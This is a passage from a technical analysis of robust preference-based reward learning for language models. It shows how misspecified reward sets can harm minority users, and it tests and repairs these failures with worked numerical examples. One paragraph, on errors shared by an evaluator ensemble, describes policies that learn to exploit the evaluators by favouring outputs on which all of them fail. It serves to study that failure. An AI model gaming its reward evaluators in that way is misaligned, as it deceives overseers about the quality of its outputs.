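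The bracket is the amount by which $r$ overrates the robust policy's gain. Because the inequality holds for every $r$ in the set, we can use the one nearest to the user's true reward. Call it $r^\circ$. Its error is

$$e(\hat\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \hat\pi,\, \tau_0 \sim \mu_{\text{ref}}}\Big[ \big(r^\circ(\tau) - r^\circ(\tau_0)\big) - \big(r^*(\tau) - r^*(\tau_0)\big) \Big],$$

and the user's true gain is at least $V - e(\hat\pi)$. The error matters only on trajectories that the robust policy or the reference produces, and only overrating does harm.

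In the running example with a slackness of 2 per pair, the robust policy always answers A and has a certified gain of 0.38 over "always B". A user who values A at 0.5 above B and C at 3 below B is outside the set, because no reward function in the set puts C more than 1.00 below B. This user still gains 0.5, because the policy never answers C. A second user values A at 0.5 below B. The nearest reward function in the set puts A 0.38 above B, so its error for this user is 0.88. The lower bound on the user's gain is therefore 0.38 − 0.88 = −0.50, which equals the actual gain.

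The developer cannot compute the error, because it depends on $r^*$. Suppose, however, that $r^\circ$ has a root-mean-square error of at most $\varepsilon$ on the reward differences in the data. Then

$$e(\hat\pi) \le C_{\hat\pi}\, \varepsilon,$$

where $C_{\hat\pi}$ is the coverage coefficient with the robust policy in the target's place and the sign of the error reversed. This gives up a main attraction of the method. When the true reward is in the set, the data need to cover only the target policy. Otherwise they need to cover the robust policy too, and the developer doesn't know which policy that is until training ends. In the running example, the coefficient is at most 1.02 for "always A" and 5.1 for "always C", so an error of 0.5 on the data allows an error of at most 0.51 for "always A" but 2.55 for "always C".

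The comparator guarantee gains two extra terms, which measure by how much $r^\circ$ overrates the robust policy and by how much it underrates the target. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, similarly split the expected regret of policies trained on a single fitted reward into a part that comes from the wrong model and a part that comes from the variance of the fit. Their method uses a second, more flexible preference model to reduce the variance, but it leaves the error from the wrong model unchanged. In the robust method, more data can increase that error, because it shrinks the set, and the nearest member of a smaller set may be farther from the true reward.

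### How more data can remove the protection

Suppose 60% of users value response $a$ at 2 units above response $b$, and the other 40% value $b$ at 2 units above $a$. Each user follows the Bradley-Terry model, so they pick their favourite 88.1% of the time. In the pooled data, $a$ wins

$$0.6 \times 0.881 + 0.4 \times 0.119 = 57.6\%$$

of the comparisons, which corresponds to a fitted difference of 0.31. The reference gives each response half the time. The table uses an interval of two standard errors around the fit and assumes that the sample matches the expected share of wins.

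| Comparisons | Interval for $a$ minus $b$ | Robust policy | Certified gain | True gain of the 60% | True gain of the 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | [−0.10, 0.71] | Half $a$, half $b$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | [0.18, 0.44] | Always $a$ | 0.09 | 1 | −1 |
| 100,000 | [0.29, 0.32] | Always $a$ | 0.15 | 1 | −1 |

With 100 comparisons, the interval includes zero and the policy stays at the reference, although neither group's reward is in the set. The minority avoid a loss only because the interval still includes some reward functions that slightly favour $b$. After about 174 comparisons it no longer does, and the policy moves to $a$. More data then raises the certified gain, while each minority user still loses 1.

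The certified gain is supposed to hold for every user, but it does not for 40% of them. A developer might still accept the change, because the average user gains 0.2. After about 1,900 comparisons, the interval excludes even the average of the users' true differences, which is 0.4.

### Hidden context and the best wrong reward function

When no model in a class is correct, maximum likelihood generally converges on the one whose predictions are closest, in KL divergence, to the process that produced the data (Halbert White, 1982). *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows how this applies to direct preference optimisation, where each pair of responses is weighted by how often people compared it. A reward set with a fixed slackness therefore shrinks around the wrong reward function that fits best, and which one fits best depends partly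 on which comparisons the developer collected.

In the example with $a$ and $b$, the reward model's inputs do not include who made each comparison. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such information hidden context, which includes anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as the criterion a labeller had in mind or the day of the week. They prove that, when all pairs of responses are equally common in the data, the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the probability that a random labeller prefers a given response to a random alternative.

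This ranking gives little weight to how strongly people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users value other content 1 unit more than the grant information, while 20% value the grant information 5 units more than other content. On average, users value the grant information 0.2 units more than other content, but the pooled fit rates it 0.35 units lower. If the current chatbot always includes the information and serves as the reference, the robust policy will drop it once there are enough comparisons. Each low-income student then loses 5 units, while every other user gains 1.

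A better algorithm cannot solve this with the same data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data.

How often one response appears in the data can also change how the fit ranks two others, and therefore what the policy does with them. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) describes two equally common types of user. One type values three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other values them at 3, 9 and 4, so the second response has the highest average. The fit ranks the second response above the first when the third makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives, but the order reverses at 4%, even with unlimited comparisons.

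### A wrong link between reward and choice

The set can also miss the true reward when there is only one user. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models labellers who notice some differences more easily than others. It assumes that the log-odds of a choice equal the reward difference multiplied by an attention factor that varies from pair to pair, plus a default tendency. A near-even split can then mean that two responses are about equally good, or that one is much better and few people notice.

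Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. Labellers choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time, so the majority is right about every pair. But if all three pairs are equally common, the fitted reward puts B 0.12 above A, because labellers choose B over C so often. If the reference policy always picks A and the slackness is 2, then after roughly 2,300 comparisons every reward function in the set ranks B above A. The robust policy then switches to B, and the user's true reward falls from 2 to 1.

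*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a related counterexample with four responses in two groups. The log-odds in comparisons between the groups favour the first group on average, but the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward is lower on average for that group.

Skalse and Abate ask whether a small error in the behavioural model leads to a small or large error in the reward. For the Bradley-Terry model, the error in the reward is largest where the logistic curve is flat. An error of one percentage point in the choice probability changes the fitted reward difference by 0.04 near a probability of 0.5, but by 0.70 between 0.98 and 0.99.

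### Qualities that the reward class leaves out

A reward class may lack the features needed to express what a user values. Gopalan and colleagues illustrate the problem with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. Their policy has only one adjustable number, and near the starting policy it can represent only rewards proportional to (1, −1, 0). Nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, so the fit puts the first about 1 unit above the third, which forces the second about 1 unit below the third. The trained policy then has a lower average true reward than the starting policy, even with unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

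If the robust method uses the same narrow class, with "always the second response" as the reference, then with enough data its policy always gives the first response. The certified gain is close to 2, but the true gain is −1. If most comparisons had been between the first two responses, the same class would have ranked the second response highest.

A learned reward can also include something that users don't value. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models it as a mixture of true acceptability and a spurious feature that happens to be favoured in the preference data. In a simple example from its appendix, training on such a reward lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive in training.

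### Labellers who err, or who are not the users

If labellers share a bias, a set built from their choices can fit the data perfectly and still exclude the true reward. Suppose they add 1 unit to the reward of any answer that sounds confident. A user values a careful answer 0.5 more than a confident one, but the labels favour the confident answer by 0.5. Xing points out that a Bradley-Terry reward fits such a bias exactly, so no test of fit on these comparisons will reveal it. If the reference is an even mixture of the two answers and there is enough data, the robust policy always gives the confident answer, and the user loses 0.25 relative to the reference.

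Random errors shrink the fitted difference for any one pair without reversing it, but they shrink large differences proportionally more than small ones. Suppose labellers record the wrong preference 10% of the time. A true difference of 1 is then fitted as 0.78, and a true difference of 5 as 2.14. Now consider a change that improves the answers to 80% of prompts by 1 unit and worsens the rest by 5. Its true gain is −0.20, but its fitted gain is +0.19. With enough comparisons, robust optimisation would make this change.

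Even careful labellers may have different tastes from the people who use the system. *Whose Gold?* (2026) studies a dataset labelled by both ordinary crowdworkers and screened experts, and finds large disagreement between the two groups on individual comparisons. Three language models used as judges all agreed more often with the crowd's majority than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. A reward set built from labels by the crowd or such judges could therefore exclude expert users' rewards, and collecting more labels from the same crowd would make this more likely.

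### Errors shared by an ensemble

The bound also shows how far the true gain can fall below the certified gain when a whole ensemble shares an error. If every member overrates long answers by 2 units, and the robust policy writes long answers where the reference writes short ones, a policy with a certified gain of 0.5 can have a true gain as low as −1.5.

Checking how closely the members' errors correlate is only a partial test. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites a result that pairwise correlations between models cannot show how often they all fail together. A policy that has learned to exploit the ensemble will favour outputs on which every member fails.

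### Signs that the set is wrong

If a more flexible model predicts held-out comparisons clearly better than the best reward function in the class, the class or the assumed link is wrong. Good predictions are much weaker evidence that both are right. In the example with $a$ and $b$, the fit correctly predicts that $a$ will win 57.6% of held-out comparisons.

A sharper test is to add up the log-odds around a closed loop of comparisons, which sum to zero under the Bradley-Terry model. In the attention example, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A are 0.4, 2.0 and −0.4, which sum to 2.0. Xing applied this idea to 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two language models. The votes covered 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the squared log-odds, whereas sampling noise alone would produce a share above 3.5% only one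 time in twenty. The test therefore rejects every explanation that gives each model a single score.

The misfit was small, at about 0.0013 bits per comparison after a rough correction for noise, and the evidence for it weakened when ties counted as half a win for each side. Differences between voters or prompts could also have caused the cycles, so the test doesn't identify the cause of the misfit.

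To detect disagreement between people, the developer must know which answers came from the same person. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the distribution of tastes among mixed labellers, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more responses. Asking each person the same question twice can still show that a mixture exists. In the example with $a$ and $b$, people would give the same answer both times in 79% of cases, compared with 51% if everyone shared the fitted difference of 0.31. Fifty people would usually be enough to distinguish the two cases, though the second question should use different wording so that people don't just repeat a remembered answer.

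With more answers per person, the developer can look for users whose choices no reward function in the set predicts. Suppose each user makes ten comparisons of the same kind as $a$ against $b$. After 1,000 pooled comparisons, the reward function in the set that is most favourable to $b$ gives it a 45.5% chance of being chosen. Under that function, fewer than one user in 200 would choose $b$ nine or ten times. Among the minority in the example, 66% would do so. Out of 1,000 users, about 265 would choose $b$ that often, compared with five or fewer if every user's true reward function were in the set.

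Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a test that does not need labellers' identities. Their reward model gives each response a distribution of scores, and they measure the share of the total variation that comes from differences between responses rather than from the spread within each distribution. On a public dataset, this share was 0.89 for comparisons about helpfulness and 0.77 for comparisons about harmlessness. When they combined the two kinds of comparison without telling the model which criterion applied, the share fell to 0.53. No particular value shows that a set is wrong, so a developer would need similarly separated datasets for comparison.

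The most direct test is to collect fresh labels comparing the robust policy's outputs with the reference's. This solves the coverage problem by measuring the error on the trajectories where it matters. However, the developer must analyse the results user by user. In the example, people would prefer $a$ to $b$ 57.6% of the time in a pooled test, so the policy would pass even though it left 40% of users worse off.

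Testing a random sample of users can limit the share who may be worse off than under the reference, but it cannot certify the outcome for the worst-off user. Suppose none of $m$ randomly chosen users falls below the reference. If a share $q$ of all users did, the probability of this result would be $(1-q)^m$, which drops below 5% when $q$ is larger than about $3/m$. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that at most about $3/m$ of users are worse off. For a sample of 300, that limit is 1%, or 10,000 people in a population of a million. If the individual tests detect only two thirds of the users who lose, the limit rises to about $4.5/m$. To have a 95% chance of finding the only harmed user in a million, the developer would have to test 950,000 people.

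### Repairs and what they cost

One remedy is to enlarge the set. In the example with $a$ and $b$, the set has to include a difference of −2 to contain the minority's reward. With 1,000 comparisons, this requires a slackness of about 600, compared with the usual 2. The required slackness grows in proportion to the number of comparisons, so any fixed value eventually becomes too small. With the larger set, the policy returns to the even reference, which protects the minority but means the majority lose the gain of 1 each that they would have had.

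A tempered set multiplies every log-likelihood by a number $\eta$ below 1, which is the same as dividing the slackness by $\eta$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the set from 1,000 comparisons is as wide as an ordinary set from 100, and the policy stays at the reference. The policy still moves to $a$ eventually, but after about 1,740 comparisons instead of 174. To prevent the move, the developer has to lower $\eta$ as the data grow, keeping the effective number of comparisons at or below some limit. This amounts to assuming that part of the error will never average out. The tests above give some idea of how large that part is.

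Giving each user a separate set removes the disagreement from the data. Everyone in the example gains 1 if each user also gets a separate policy, but if all users share one policy, the minimum over their sets keeps it at the even reference. A user with a difference of 2 between two responses needs roughly ten comparisons before the interval for that one difference excludes zero. Shirali and colleagues add that individual reward models take considerable training and storage. They tried to avoid separate reward models by training one policy directly on labels from every type of user. Their loss function converges on the right policy but uses only the comparisons on which all types agree, and they prove that no loss that converges on the right policy can use the rest. In the example with $a$ and $b$, one labeller from each group would agree on only 21% of comparisons, so the method would discard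 the other 79%.

Shirali and colleagues raise another objection to worst-case rules. They prove that, under weak conditions, a rule for combining users' rewards gives the same ranking for every reward function consistent with the users' choices only if it is an affine combination, such as an average. Taking the lowest raw reward fails this test because each user's rewards include an arbitrary constant. Subtracting each user's reward for a shared reference removes that constant. The proof doesn't rule out taking the minimum of the resulting gains, because it covers only rules that combine users' rewards for one response at a time.

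Partial pooling is a less demanding compromise. It estimates each person's rating pattern but draws the estimate towards the group's pattern. *PEBS* (2026) proposes it for when people use a rating scale differently, since a fully pooled model fits an average rater who may not match any actual one. Partial pooling helps people who have given few ratings. For someone with unusual tastes, it moves the estimate away from their true preferences, so the developer should keep that person's reward set wide.

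Other methods try to discount unreliable labels. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that each label is correct and weights it accordingly. This raised win rates on a standard benchmark by up to 7.0% over ordinary versions of the same training methods. The approach is better suited to careless labelling than to sincere disagreement. In the example with $a$ and $b$, the minority contradict most other people, so such a method could mistake them for unreliable labellers and push the policy further towards $a$.

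When the problem is coverage, the developer can collect new comparisons of the responses that the robust policy produces. The algorithm of Pace and colleagues asks people to compare simulated trajectories chosen to narrow down which policy could be best, though their theory still assumes that the true reward is in the class. The policy may produce new responses after each round of comparisons, so the developer may need several rounds. If the new labels are anonymous, they will not help the minority, because people will still prefer $a$ 57.6% of the time.

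*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) takes another approach to a wrong preference model. Its method remains consistent if either the preference model or the reference policy is correctly specified. Developers often know the reference policy exactly, so the method often protects against a wrong link function. But a method that is consistent for a population's pooled preferences can still harm the people who disagree with the majority.

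### If the set contains every reward function

The developer could try to avoid misspecification altogether by allowing every reward function with values between 0 and $r_{\max}$. For a given policy, the adversary then assigns 0 to each trajectory that the policy produces more often than the reference, and $r_{\max}$ to each one that it produces less often. The smallest gain is

$$\min_r g(\pi; r) = -\frac{r_{\max}}{2} \sum_\tau \big| \pi(\tau) - \mu_{\text{ref}}(\tau) \big|.$$

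This is negative for every policy except the reference itself. The robust policy is therefore the reference, with a certified gain of zero, however many comparisons people make. The same happens on a smaller scale in Liu, Sun and Zheng's set, for behaviour that the reference never shows.

If the set contains every bounded reward function, it covers every user with bounded rewards, but the guarantee is only as good as the baseline. If the current system serves some users badly, the robust policy will serve them equally badly.

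The formula also implies that the certified gain can be positive only if the set excludes some reward functions under which the policy is worse than the reference. In the running example, the excluded functions include every one that ranks A below B, so the set leaves out the true reward of anyone who prefers B.
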